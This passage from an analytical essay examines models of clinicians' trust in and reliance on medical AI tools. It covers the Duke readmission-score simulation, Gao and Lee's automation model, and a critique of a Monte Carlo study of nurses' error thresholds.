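This is her long-run average trust. A doctor who has a bad experience in one case out of ten will have an average trust of 0.9/1.3, or about 0.69. This average depends only on the ratio of a and b, though their sizes affect how quickly she reaches it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* supports a ratio above 1, but the choice of 4 is arbitrary.

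Now suppose that the AI is right in 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. Under a light load the doctor notices 80% of its errors. Under a heavy load she notices 30%, and each error she misses looks to her like good advice. For hard cases under a light load, q is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, and her trust settles at 0.76/1.72 = 0.44. The other combinations work the same way:

| | Light load: q | Light load: trust | Heavy load: q | Heavy load: trust |
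|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy cases** | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.015 | 0.94 |
| **Hard cases** | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.72 |

Trust rises with workload because a busy doctor notices fewer of the AI's errors, and it rises most on hard cases. Shamszare and colleagues found the opposite.

A simulation of patients' trust shows the same effect on a larger scale. Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias*, modelled how Black and White Americans come to trust medical care that uses an AI to screen for a disease. They developed a causal loop diagram in video calls with community participants, then turned it into a system dynamics model. In one reinforcing loop, people who trust medical care seek treatment more often, and successful treatment raises trust. In a balancing loop, more screening leads to more missed diagnoses,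 and the resulting deaths lower trust.

Kuhlberg and colleagues then simulated a campaign that increased screening by 15%. The AI appeared to improve at first because it produced more positive diagnoses, although its accuracy had not changed. Its reputation fell back only when patients whose disease it had missed returned with symptoms.

The modellers also set the simulated AI to perform worse for Black patients than for White patients, but it appeared to perform better. Fewer of the Black patients with a missed diagnosis came back for a second opinion, so fewer of the AI's errors were discovered. In another run, developers collected training data from each group until the AI seemed good enough for that group. They slowed down sooner for Black patients because the AI's errors were less visible in that group. A hospital that judges a tool by the complaints it receives could similarly overestimate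 its performance on the busiest wards.

### Counting wasted time as a bad experience

A busy doctor may resent a tool for more than its errors. It may alert her about a patient she has already treated, or make a recommendation she can't assess without opening three more screens. She might not mind either on a quiet shift, but on a full ward they take time from other patients.

Suppose that under a heavy load she counts such advice as a bad experience. On easy cases, where she can dismiss it at a glance, this raises q by 0.025 to 0.04, and trust returns to 0.86, the same as under a light load. On hard cases, where she may spend ten minutes on it and still be unsure, it raises q by 0.30 to 0.39, and trust drops to 0.61/2.17 = 0.28, compared with 0.44 under a light load.

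This matches the published pattern of stable trust on simple tasks and declining trust on complex ones. The match is not evidence for the two added numbers, because they were worked backwards from that result. Including wasted time changes the effect of workload on trust in hard cases from an increase of 0.28 to a decrease of 0.16, which shows how much that one assumption matters.

The condition behind the reversal depends less on the particular numbers. A heavier workload lowers q because the doctor notices fewer errors, but raises it because she resents more of the advice. Her trust falls only if the second effect is larger. In this example, she stops noticing half of the AI's errors when she is busy, which is 2.5% of recommendations on easy cases and 15% on hard ones. A heavy load therefore lowers her trust only if the share of recommendations she resents for wasting her time rises by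 more than those amounts.

Recommendations that waste the clinician's time must also be much more common on hard cases. If one recommendation in ten wasted her time regardless of difficulty, a heavy load would lower her trust on easy cases from 0.86 to 0.66 and raise it on hard cases from 0.44 to 0.52, the reverse of the published pattern. Advice on hard cases probably wastes more time, since it takes longer to check, but a modeller would need to know how much more.

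Under a different assumption, workload does not affect the level at which trust settles. If clinicians build trust only by verifying advice, as *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* suggests, unchecked advice might leave their trust unchanged. Suppose a doctor checks 80% of recommendations under a light load and 30% under a heavy one, and that a check always reveals whether the advice was right. The heavy load then reduces her good and bad experiences in the same proportion, so she reaches the same level of trust under either load, but it takes her about 2.7 times as many cases under the heavy one.

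| What the doctor learns from | Easy cases, light → heavy load | Hard cases, light → heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| All advice, with missed errors counted as good | 0.86 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.72 |
| Checked advice only | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.37 → 0.37 |
| All advice, plus time wasted when busy | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.44 → 0.28 |

All three rows describe plausible doctors, and a causal loop diagram of any of them would include arrows from workload to checking and from errors to trust. The direction of the result depends on details that the diagram leaves out.

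Kuhlberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behaviour "is certainly sensitive to modeling choices of mechanisms of trust." For example, they left out false positives, the healthy people whom the AI wrongly flags, so needless follow-up tests can't lower trust, much as wasted time can't in the first row of the table. They also made simulated people remember deaths for twice as long as successful treatments, a figure that came from participants' discussion of their own experiences.

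Expertise can also push trust in either direction. An expert may waste less time on hard cases because she can see at once that a recommendation is irrelevant. If wasted time adds only 0.15 to her q instead of 0.30, her trust on hard cases stays at 0.44 under a heavy load, which fits the finding that experts' trust holds up better. But an expert may also keep noticing errors when she is busy. If she notices 60% of them instead of 30%, her q rises to 0.33 and her trust falls to 0.34. That is still higher than the less experienced doctor's 0.28, but the gap is smaller because she notices more of the tool's mistakes.

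### When starting trust decides the outcome

So far, the doctor's checking has depended only on her workload. The reinforcing loop requires it to depend on her trust as well. Suppose that on hard cases she notices 80% of errors when her trust is below 0.5 and 30% when it is 0.5 or higher. If we ignore workload and wasted time, q is 0.24 when her trust is below 0.5 and 0.09 otherwise.

Two doctors now use the same tool on similar patients but start with slightly different levels of trust in it, 0.45 and 0.55. The more sceptical doctor checks closely and keeps finding errors, and her trust settles at an average of 0.44. The other checks little and finds few errors, and his trust settles at 0.72. In every 100 hard cases the tool makes 30 errors, of which the sceptical doctor misses 6 and her colleague misses 21.

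The second doctor's trust of 0.72 is close to the AI's accuracy of 70% by coincidence, not because she is well calibrated. If she noticed every error, her trust would settle at 0.37, since each bad experience has four times the weight of a good one in the rule. In this model, T is a level of trust and not an estimate of accuracy, so a match between the two numbers doesn't show whether she follows the right recommendations.

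On easy cases, starting trust doesn't change where a doctor ends up. Even one who starts at 0.20 finds few errors, however closely she checks. Her trust rises past 0.5, she begins to check less, and she ends up at 0.94 like everyone else. With these numbers, two separate outcomes are possible only if the AI is wrong between 25% and 67% of the time. A hospital's efforts to shape early expectations would therefore matter most where the tool is mediocre. Raising starting trust there could do harm by moving clinicians into the group that misses most of the errors.

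This result describes average changes, and chance in individual cases weakens it. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, three good experiences in a row would raise the sceptical doctor's trust from 0.44 to 0.52, where she begins to check less. She has a 44% chance of this in her next three cases. Two noticed errors in a row would lower her colleague's trust from 0.72 to 0.46. Both doctors would therefore move between the two levels, spending most of their time near the upper one because it takes a cluster of errors to leave it. After enough cases, nobody could tell which doctor had started where.

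First impressions last longer when each experience changes trust less. If each experience changed trust by a tenth as much, the sceptical doctor would need 23 good experiences in a row to raise her trust from 0.44 to above 0.5, and she would typically stay below 0.5 for hundreds of cases.

### Seeing a tool's performance only while using it

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, built a closed loop of this kind for people who supervise industrial machinery, and compared it with what real people did. Their simulated operator runs a plant under automatic control or by hand. She repeats four steps:

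1. She updates her beliefs about how capable the automation is and how capable she is by hand.
2. Her trust moves part of the way towards her belief about the automation, and her self-confidence moves part of the way towards her belief about herself. Random noise affects both.
3. She subtracts her self-confidence from her trust to get her preference for automatic control.
4. She switches to manual control only if this preference falls below a negative threshold, and switches back only if it rises above a positive one.

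In symbols, the rule for trust is:

new T = (1 − s) × T + s × (belief about the automation) + noise

The fraction s sets how quickly trust follows belief. At s = 0 trust would not respond to the automation's performance at all, and at s = 1 it would not depend on its earlier level. Gao and Lee used 0.5, a value that had fitted earlier data on a similar task.

The model represents trust and reliance separately, which makes it more realistic than one that equates agreement with trust. An operator's trust can fall before her reliance changes, because her preference must first cross the threshold. She can also stop relying on the automation without trusting it any less, if she becomes more confident in herself.

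The comparison data came from 24 people who ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials, some of which had faults in the automatic or the manual controls. People tended to stay in one mode for a whole trial. The model reproduced this habit only with a suitable threshold, and simulated operators switched constantly without one. In the condition Gao and Lee used for these comparisons, the full model explained 79% of the variation in the data, compared with 48% without random noise and 6% without the threshold.

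Across the four versions of the experiment, the full model explained 74% to 79% of the variation. Gao and Lee fitted some of its settings to these same data, so the model would probably do worse on a new group of operators. Even so, the data support the model's feedback loop more firmly than a hypothetical scenario could.

Simulated operators who began with a bias towards automation behaved very differently from unbiased ones, while an initial bias towards manual control made little difference. This was because every trial began under automatic control, so operators always saw how well the automation was working and soon corrected a low opinion of it. They saw how well they could run the plant by hand only when they took over, so an operator who underestimated her own skill might never take over and so never discover her mistake.

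In a hospital the bias could run the other way. A doctor constantly sees the results of her own work, but with some tools she sees the AI's output only if she opens it. If she doubts the tool, she won't open it, and if she doesn't open it, nothing changes her mind:

trust → (+) use of the tool → (+) good advice seen → (+) trust

This loop has no minus signs, so it is reinforcing and can keep trust low as easily as it can build it. It also explains Choudhury's remark in a viewpoint article that a clinician needs some trust in a technology before she will use it for the first time. Her experience with the technology can shape her trust only after that first use.

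A sepsis alert that appears unprompted avoids part of this problem because the doctor always sees the advice, but she still has to learn whether it was right. Choudhury expects clinicians to follow AI only when it matches both their own judgement and the standard protocol, because they bear the blame if following it harms a patient. A doctor who works this way never acts on advice that would correct her own judgement. Unless someone reviews the advice she rejected and tells her how those patients fared, she is unlikely to find out that some of it was right.

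## A simulation built with hospital staff at Duke

Some tools give clinicians almost no chance to see whether they work. In November 2017, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced a score that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Staff later described its use as fading. Sperber, Haas and colleagues (2026) asked them why and built a system dynamics model from their answers in *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*.

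The score comes from Epic, which supplies the hospital's electronic records. A statistical formula rates each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every four hours, using information such as age, diagnoses, laboratory results and medication. Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues (2020) report in *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical* that the score appeared as a coloured column in the patient lists of doctors and case managers (who arrange care after discharge). Duke estimated that staff could arrange extra help for about a quarter of discharges, so it set the threshold to flag the riskiest quarter in red. Doctors were supposed to discuss each flagged patient with a case manager, who might book an early follow-up visit or arrange help at home.

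The hospital also had a financial reason to prevent readmissions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs public health insurance, can cut a hospital's inpatient payments by up to 3% if too many patients return.

### Drawing the diagram with staff

In group model building, people who live with a problem help build a model of it. *Application of group model building in implementation research* (Estrada-Magbanua, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as a way to draw out how people perceive a problem, its causes and its possible solutions. An arrow in the resulting diagram therefore shows what participants believe, which may not match what happens.

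Sperber and colleagues held three workshops of 5 to 10 people each. The participants were case managers, physical and occupational therapists, and resident physicians (doctors in specialist training). Facilitators led the discussion while a "wall builder" drew the quantities and arrows on a whiteboard, where participants could also draw. The researchers matched quotations from the transcripts to parts of the diagram and merged the three workshops' results into one causal loop diagram. They then reviewed it with members of each group, hospital physicians, and the chief medical officer who had led the score's introduction. A team member wrote the equations, which ran in the simulation program Vensim.

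The detailed diagram may make the evidence that use declined look stronger than it is. Sperber and colleagues do not report how many times staff looked at the score. The facilitators also opened the workshops by presenting declining use as the problem to explain, which may have influenced what participants remembered.

### Why staff stopped looking at the score

Many staff did not know the score existed or what it could do. Training had dropped off after the first push, trained people had left, and the COVID-19 pandemic had taken up everyone's attention. One doctor pointed out that residents train the interns who will train the next group, so if today's residents don't know about a tool, no one will know about it in four years.

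The case managers gave a more encouraging reason for needing the alert less. A red alert had originally prompted them to ask a patient more questions, such as whether he had insurance to pay for his medicines. Over time they learned from the alerts which patients to ask, and the questions became part of their normal assessment. They hadn't necessarily lost trust in the score, and their patients may have kept benefiting from the extra questions.

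Lack of authority was another obstacle, since a resident could trust the score completely and still be unable to act on it. A doctor said it was "kind of futile" to aim the score at residents and case managers if other people made the decisions.

Some comments were closer to distrust. One resident said that staff had no evidence that the score made a difference. A physical therapist wanted to know what went into it, which would have been hard to explain in full because Epic did not allow Gallagher and colleagues to publish the formula's variables or their weights.

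### From arrows to equations

Repenning (1999) argues in *A Simulation-Based Approach to Understanding the Dynamics of Innovation Implementation* for simulating causal diagrams, because people are bad at predicting mentally how even a small feedback system will behave.

Sperber, Gao and colleagues, in *Learning from the Adoption of a Readmissions Clinical Decision Support Tool*, an earlier conference version of the Duke study, print the equations in full. The model treats awareness as the number of trained staff, which rises as people are trained and falls as they leave. The other main equations, in words, are:

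alert use = share of staff trained × share of discharges in which trained staff look at the score

readmissions avoided = alert use × share of discharges flagged red × effectiveness of acting on a red alert

penalty = (readmission rate − CMS goal) / CMS goal

perceived success = readmissions avoided per month / required evidence

institutional interest = (penalty + perceived success) / conflicting priorities

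individual interest = institutional interest + perceived success

Institutional and individual interest each have a maximum of 1, which stands for full attention. Institutional interest sets the pace of training. Over about three months, staff adjust how often they look at the score to match their individual interest.

The simulated hospital discharges 100 patients a month. Without the score, 5% of them are readmitted, and the CMS goal is 2.5%. The penalty therefore starts at (5 − 2.5)/2.5 = 1, which gives the hospital full interest in the score. In these runs, the score flags exactly the 5 patients who would otherwise return, and acting on a flag always prevents the readmission, so readmissions would fall to zero if staff acted on every flag.

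"Required evidence" is the number of readmissions that staff must avoid each month before they regard the score as a clear success. It represents how visible the benefit is, and a lower number means staff notice the benefit more easily.

### Three runs of the model

The first run has strong outside pressure, quick training and low staff turnover. The second raises attention to conflicting priorities from 1 to 5, to represent a pandemic or a campaign to shorten hospital stays. The third keeps those conflicting priorities but cuts the required evidence from 100 patients a month to 3.5. Sperber and colleagues show the runs as graphs. Solving the printed equations for the levels at which each run settles gives these figures:

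| | Strong pressure | More conflicting priorities | Visible benefit as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting priorities | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Required evidence (patients a month) | 100 | 100 | 3.5 |
| Institutional interest (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Staff trained | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| Red alerts used | 34% | 14% | 91% |
| Readmission rate | 3.3% | 4.3% | 0.5% |

In the first run, interest in the score fades because the score works. Each avoided readmission brings the hospital closer to the CMS goal, which shrinks the penalty and gives the hospital less reason to care. This balancing loop stops the hospital short of its goal. Staff would have to use half the red alerts to meet it, but the penalty would then be zero and hardly anyone would still be looking at the alerts.

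A little algebra shows where the process stops. Leaving aside the few untrained staff and the tiny effect of perceived success, attention equals the penalty, and the penalty equals 1 − 2 × alert use. Use therefore settles where:

alert use = 1 − 2 × alert use

The solution is one third, close to the 34% from the full equations. Dividing the right-hand side by 5 for the second run gives one seventh, or 14%. Nearly all the drop in use comes from lower attention, since the share of trained staff falls by only three percentage points.

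This limit does not apply in the third run because staff no longer depend on the penalty for motivation. They see that the score has helped, so they look at it more often and prevent more readmissions, which gives them more evidence that it helps. Once they use 70% of the alerts, they avoid 3.5 readmissions a month and give the score their full attention. Use then stays high even though the readmission rate is far below the goal.

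The second and third runs differ largely because of the two values chosen for required evidence. At most 5 readmissions a month can be avoided, so a requirement of 100 can never be met, and perceived success can never rise above 0.05. Runs with that requirement remove almost all of the benefit that staff can see. Lowering it to 10 would raise use only from 14% to 23%. Use would reach 61% at 5, and it reaches 91% at 3.5. A hospital that made the benefit somewhat more visible might therefore gain very little, and nobody has measured where real staff would fall on this scale.

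Sperber and colleagues report that institutional interest is even lower in the third run than in the second, but this result depends on how the model calculates the penalty. The penalty turns negative when the hospital beats its goal, so good performance reduces interest. A real hospital that beats its goal pays no penalty. If the formula stopped at zero, institutional interest in the third run would settle at about 0.28, twice its level in the second.

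### Does the model explain the decline?

The staff said that use fell over time, but it does not fall appreciably in any of the three runs. In the first, interest drops by two thirds while use climbs from zero and levels off at about a third. The loop explains why use might stop growing, but not the decline that the workshops set out to explain.

The equations can produce a decline in use if something changes partway through. If a pandemic raised conflicting priorities from 1 to 5 after the hospital had settled at 34% use, use would fall to 14%. This scenario fits the staff's account of competing demands better than the published second run, in which the conflict is present from the first month.

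The model also leaves more than 90% of staff trained in every run, whereas many of the real staff were unaware of the score. It assumes that training everyone takes a month and that staff turnover is 1% a month, which seems optimistic for a teaching hospital, where new doctors arrive every year.

The simulation's first run shows a rapid early fall in readmissions, but Gallagher and colleagues found that the rate at Duke's main hospital was stable at about 12% throughout 2018 and 2019. If readmissions did not fall, success in preventing them cannot have reduced the pressure to use the score, at least in those years. The data don't prove that the score had no effect, because they start after its introduction and count only patients who returned to Duke's own hospitals.

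The idea that outside pressure starts an effort and visible results sustain it predates the Duke workshops. In Repenning's model of how organisations take up innovations, managers push people to try something new, and results then strengthen their commitment. Scott Rockart, one of the Duke researchers, also co-wrote *Overcoming the improvement paradox* (Keating, Oliva and colleagues, 1999), a paper on why companies struggle to sustain improvement programmes that work at first. The workshops may have produced the same pattern because it is common, or because the researchers knew to look for it.

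### Too few outcomes to learn from

The staff's explanation for weak motivation is more persuasive than the simulated numbers. Doctors may get no credit for preventing a readmission because there is no event for anyone to notice, a problem Repenning and Sterman (2001) describe in the title of their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. When a patient does return, the doctor who discharged him may never hear of it.

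Gallagher and colleagues' figures show that a doctor could learn little even if she heard what happened to every patient. Of every 100 patients discharged from the main hospital, about 12 came back. The score flagged about 26 of the 100 in red, including roughly 6 of those 12. If 27% of readmissions among flagged patients are preventable, as in an overall estimate the paper cites, perfect use of the score would prevent fewer than 2 readmissions, or about one for every 15 red alerts. The third run requires 3.5 prevented readmissions per 100 discharges.

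About 25% of patients flagged in red are readmitted, and preventing 27% of these readmissions would lower the figure to about 18%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference among her own patients, a doctor would need to follow around 580 red patients who got extra help and 580 who didn't. Her trust in the score would have to come from something other than her own experience, such as published evidence or colleagues' opinions.

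The effect would be easier to see across a whole hospital than in one clinician's patients. At the same rates, a hospital with about 3,000 discharges a month would prevent about 50 readmissions. Sperber and colleagues suggest a dashboard in the electronic record that promptly shows staff such results. It could make up for the experience that individual clinicians lack, but it would hold their interest only if it showed a benefit, and the stable readmission rate leaves it in doubt whether there is one.

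The results of competing work are easier to see. Discharging clinicians can see how long each patient stays, and efforts to prevent readmissions sometimes lengthen the stay. If a doctor keeps a red patient for another day, her managers will notice the longer stay, but perhaps nobody will ever see the benefit. One physician said that doctors have time only for scores that affect their decisions "in that exact moment."

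### Interest and use without trust

The Duke model includes variables for interest in the score and use of it, but none for trust or the difficulty of a case. Sperber and colleagues used the simulation only to test whether the equations could produce the behaviour that the diagram implies. They did not fit the model to records of what staff did, which they name as future work.

Perceived success is the closest thing to trust in the equations, but unlike trust, it depends only on the current month's avoided readmissions, so the simulated staff have no memory of how the score performed before. The model represents the rarity of outcomes through required evidence, but it leaves out the delay before a doctor could learn of them, so staff perceive each success immediately.

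Mistakes can't lower perceived success either, except by reducing the number of readmissions avoided. At Duke, about three of every four patients flagged in red were not readmitted. The model can include such false alarms, but they have no effect. If the score flagged 25 patients instead of 5, the equation would make each alert a fifth as effective, and the total number of readmissions avoided would stay the same. Nothing else in the model depends on how many patients the score flags, so a score that coloured every patient red would hold the staff's interest as well as a perfect one. Anyone who has worked with frequent false alerts would doubt this.

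The model represents workload only through conflicting priorities, which describe demands on the institution's attention, not how busy a particular clinician is. These priorities lower institutional interest, which in turn lowers individual interest, but they don't weaken the effect of perceived success on individual staff. In the third run, trained staff look at the score at every discharge, however many other demands the hospital faces.

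Duke's experience with one warning score gives some reason to doubt Sperber and colleagues' suggestion that tools with faster feedback, such as alerts about deteriorating patients, may be less vulnerable to competing priorities. Scores of this type typically predict death or a transfer to intensive care within 12 to 48 hours, so nurses could learn the outcome far sooner than with readmissions. Yet *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* (Sperber, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) reports that front-line nurses ignored alerts from Duke's score, which is based on seven vital signs, 86% of the time. The nurses said they did not understand how the score worked or how to use it, and that alerts they had not accepted kept firing for the same patient.

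Duke's main hospital replaced that score with a machine-learning one that appears only around the shift changes at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. The new score is aimed mainly at the charge nurses who oversee each ward. Staff and developers have since drawn a causal loop diagram of how both scores are used, and the researchers are turning it into a second simulation. To explain the nurses' response, this simulation would need to represent interruptions and poor understanding, which the readmission model leaves out.

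## Simulating clinical error from reliance on AI advice

The Duke model tracks how often staff act on a score, but it doesn't include mistakes caused by acting on it. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, August 2026) estimates how accurate an AI tool must be for nurses to rely on it without making too many errors. The study used a Monte Carlo simulation with no nurse participants. In this method, a computer repeatedly draws random values from chosen distributions and averages the results.

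### From reliance to error

The first equation predicts reliance, meaning the probability that a clinician follows the AI:

reliance = 0.471 + 0.201A − 0.20E + 0.20C + 0.10(A × E) + 0.10(A × C)

- **A** is the AI's accuracy, from 0 to 1.
- **E** is the clinician's experience in years, divided by 10.
- **C** is the complexity of the task: 0 for low, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for high.

Tajima fitted only the first two numbers to data and chose the other four on theoretical grounds. Experienced clinicians can draw on their own knowledge, so E lowers reliance. Mental load makes people more likely to use decision aids, so C raises reliance.

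The second equation turns reliance into error:

error = reliance × (1 − A)

For a newly qualified nurse on a complex task, with an AI that is right 70% of the time, E is 0 and C is 1:

reliance = 0.471 + 0.20 + (0.201 + 0.10) × 0.7 = 0.88

error = 0.88 × 0.3 = 0.26

She would get about one decision in four wrong. Tajima repeated this for three levels each of accuracy, experience and complexity, which makes 27 conditions, and ran 10,000 trials of each. Some of the results:

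| AI accuracy | Novice, simple task | Novice, complex task | Ten years' experience, simple task | Ten years' experience, complex task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 41% | 21% | 34% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 26% | 14% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 9% | 5% | 8% |

The 270,000 trials add almost no information beyond the two equations. Each trial adds random noise to the reliance and error rates, but the noise averages out to zero, so a reader could calculate the same table directly from the equations. The spread that Tajima reports around each result comes only from this added noise.

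The error equation counts a mistake only when the nurse follows wrong advice. If she rejects the advice, the model counts her as right, even when the advice was correct. Taken literally, the equation implies that the safest policy is to ignore the AI altogether, because the error rate is zero when reliance is zero.

This also explains why experience looks protective in the table. The experienced nurse follows less of the AI's advice, right or wrong, and ignoring good advice doesn't count against her in the model. Tajima cites Kücking and colleagues' finding that experienced clinicians had higher odds of a correct decision, but this doesn't show that they relied on the AI less.

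### Why the accuracy thresholds barely move

The study's main results are the minimum AI accuracies that keep predicted error below a target. For a novice on a complex task, the AI must be right 89.4% of the time to keep error below 10%, and 77.9% of the time to keep it below 20%. For a nurse with ten years' experience on a simple task, the minimums are 80.6% and 53.9%.

Tajima resampled the source experiments to see how far these thresholds might be off. The fitted effect of accuracy on reliance (the 0.201 in the equation) turned out to be very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.234. Yet the 10% threshold for the novice on a complex task stayed between 0.877 and 0.898. Rearranging the error equation shows why:

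threshold = 1 − (target error / reliance)

With a 10% error target, a nurse who follows every recommendation needs an AI with an accuracy of 0.90. If she follows 80% of them, she needs 0.875. The required accuracy can never exceed 0.90, and it is close to 0.90 whenever reliance is high. A hospital could have calculated 0.90 without any data by assuming that novices follow every recommendation. Fitting the model to data from 3,502 people lowered the figure to 0.894.

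The assumed numbers matter more. Reversing the sign of the complexity coefficient, so that clinicians rely on AI less when a task is complex, lowers the novice's error from 0.26 to 0.14. Her 10% threshold falls to 0.805. That looks like a modest change, but it means that the AI could be wrong in 19.5% of cases instead of 10.6%. (This keeps the fitted baseline of 0.471. Refitting it to the same data would give an error of about 0.20 and a threshold of about 0.86.)

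None of the source experiments varied case complexity, so their data can't show whether it increases or decreases reliance on AI advice. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study trusted advice less on harder cases, as did the simulated clinicians in Shamszare and colleagues' study, but trust can fall while reliance rises.

Tajima first changed each of the four assumed coefficients by 20%, and no predicted error rate moved by more than two percentage points. But a 20% change can't reverse a coefficient's sign. Tajima then ran a broader test that better reflects how little is known, drawing all four coefficients at random 50,000 times and allowing each to change sign. The median 10% threshold for the novice on a complex task was then 0.844, and it was 0.70 or lower in about one draw in six.

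Tajima also concludes that there is no "dangerous middle", a range of moderate accuracy in which errors peak because people trust the AI too much. The straight-line reliance equation guarantees this result. As long as baseline reliance is above zero, error can peak only where the AI is right less than half the time, and the simulation starts at 50% accuracy.

Errors could still peak at intermediate accuracy if nurses stop checking once a tool seems good enough. Suppose a nurse checks most of the advice from a tool that is right 70% of the time, and so follows only 40% of its wrong advice, but follows 95% of the wrong advice from a tool that is right 85% of the time. She then makes errors by following wrong advice in 12% of cases with the worse tool and about 14% with the better one.

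### Adding the clinician's own mistakes

In response to reviewers, Tajima added a joint model in which a clinician can also be wrong when she overrides the AI. If R is reliance and p is her accuracy without the AI, then:

joint error = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − p)

This changes little for the novice on a complex task, because she rarely overrides the AI. Even if she is right only 60% of the time on her own, the 10% threshold rises from 0.894 to just 0.917.

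The change is larger for experienced nurses on simple tasks. With a perfect AI, the equation gives a reliance of 0.57, so they override it 43% of the time. If they are right in 80% of those cases, they make errors in 0.43 × 0.20, or 8.6%, of all decisions. Improving the AI cannot bring the error rate below this. If they are right in only 70% of those cases, the minimum error rate is about 13%, so even a perfect AI would not meet the 10% target.

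The idea of a floor is sound, but the figure of 8.6% depends on two incompatible meanings of reliance. The experiments behind the model measured how often people's final answers agreed with the AI. On a yes-or-no question, anyone whose final answer disagrees with a perfect AI is wrong, so by that measure the floor would be the full 43%, however good the nurse is.

The lower figure makes sense only if "not following" means deciding without the AI and often reaching the same answer. In that case, agreement is the wrong measure of reliance, because a nurse who is right about 95% of simple cases would agree with a perfect AI on 95% of them without seeing its advice.

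Küper and colleagues' dermatologists show how much this matters with real clinicians. Their final answers agreed with the AI in 67% of cases, and the AI was wrong in 21%. Putting those figures into each formula gives:

| | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Main model | 14% |
| Joint model, with the dermatologists' unaided accuracy of 64% | 26% |
| What the dermatologists did | 35% |

The joint model falls short because it assumes that clinicians are as accurate when they go against the AI as they are in general. The dermatologists were wrong in 36% of cases on their own but in 72% of the cases where their final answer differed from the AI's. For decisions with two possible answers, a formula with separate rates for right and wrong advice avoids the problem:

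error = (share of wrong advice followed) × (1 − A) + (share of right advice rejected) × A

For the dermatologists, this is 0.56 × 0.208 + 0.295 × 0.792 = 0.35, which necessarily equals their actual error rate. To predict errors in a new setting, a modeller would need to know how both shares change with experience and complexity.

Tajima partly accounts for this by adding a factor for how often clinicians catch wrong advice, but again assumes that clinicians' own judgement is perfect. If novices follow wrong advice 70% as often as the reliance equation implies, the 20% threshold on complex tasks falls from 0.779 to 0.673, and if they follow it 50% as often, the threshold falls to 0.516. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study accepted wrong recommendations 76% as often as recommendations in general, which would put the threshold at about 0.70.

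### The speed-dating experiments behind the equation

The fitted part of the reliance equation comes from nine data points in three online experiments with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Their task was much like the one in Ahn and colleagues' study, except that both the workers and the AI gave yes-or-no answers.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether an AI's stated accuracy affects how often people agree with it. In the first experiment, 1,994 workers each judged 40 cases. Some were told that the AI had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in earlier tests, and the rest were told nothing. The AI made the same predictions for everyone and was right on 80% of the first 20 cases. Workers who were told a higher figure agreed with the AI more often, from about 75% of the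 time at a stated accuracy of 60% to about 82% at 95%.

After 20 cases, a feedback screen showed each worker their own accuracy and the AI's. The AI's stated accuracy had explained 3.6% of the variation in agreement before this feedback, but explained only 0.7% afterwards. Reliance rose in every group, including among workers who had been told the AI was 95% accurate and had just learned that it was 80% accurate.

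Yin and colleagues suggest that workers compared the AI's performance with their own rather than with its advertised accuracy. Only 68 of the 1,994 workers had done as well as the AI. A specialist who outperforms her tool might rely on it less after the same feedback. The reliance equation has no term for this comparison, and Tajima used only the data from before the feedback.

In another of their experiments, 1,042 workers each saw an AI that was right in 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases. Everyone then received identical predictions for the next 20. Workers who had seen a more accurate AI switched to its answer more often when they disagreed with it. They also agreed with it more often overall, but the evidence for this was much weaker.

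As with the dermatologists, much of this agreement may be coincidence. Participants in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. On questions with two possible answers, a person and an AI with these accuracies would agree about 58% of the time if the person ignored the AI and their mistakes were unrelated. Tajima's equation would give a reliance of 0.58 in that case.

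The third experiment comes from *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021). After 466 workers had each completed 20 tasks, the researchers told them that the AI had been right on either 50% or 80% of those tasks, then measured their reliance on it over 10 more. Workers told 80% relied on the AI more than those told 50%.

An earlier experiment in the same paper is closer to hospital conditions, because its 301 workers never learned how accurate the AI was. Lu and Yin gave each worker one of three AIs. All three were 70% accurate, but they agreed with most people's answers on 40%, 70% or 100% of the first 20 tasks, which were tasks people tend to feel confident about. Workers relied more on the AI that had agreed with them more often, even when its later predictions were wrong. Clinicians who seldom learn their patients' outcomes may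 do the same.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on detecting lies with AI help, also suggests that an AI's accuracy affects reliance mainly when people know how accurate it is. Participants who did not know switched to the AI's answer 22% to 25% of the time, with no clear difference between a poor AI and a good one. Those who knew switched 14% of the time with the poorest AI and 23% with the best.

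Tajima combined the three experiments as follows. The last column gives the effect of accuracy on reliance when fitted to each experiment alone:

| Experiment | Accuracy levels | Average agreement | Effect of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, first experiment | 60%, 70%, 90%, 95% (stated) | 0.78 | 0.158 |
| Yin and colleagues, third experiment | 55%, 80%, 100% (observed) | 0.82 | 0.037 |
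| Lu and Yin, second experiment | 50%, 80% (observed) | 0.65 | 0.023 |

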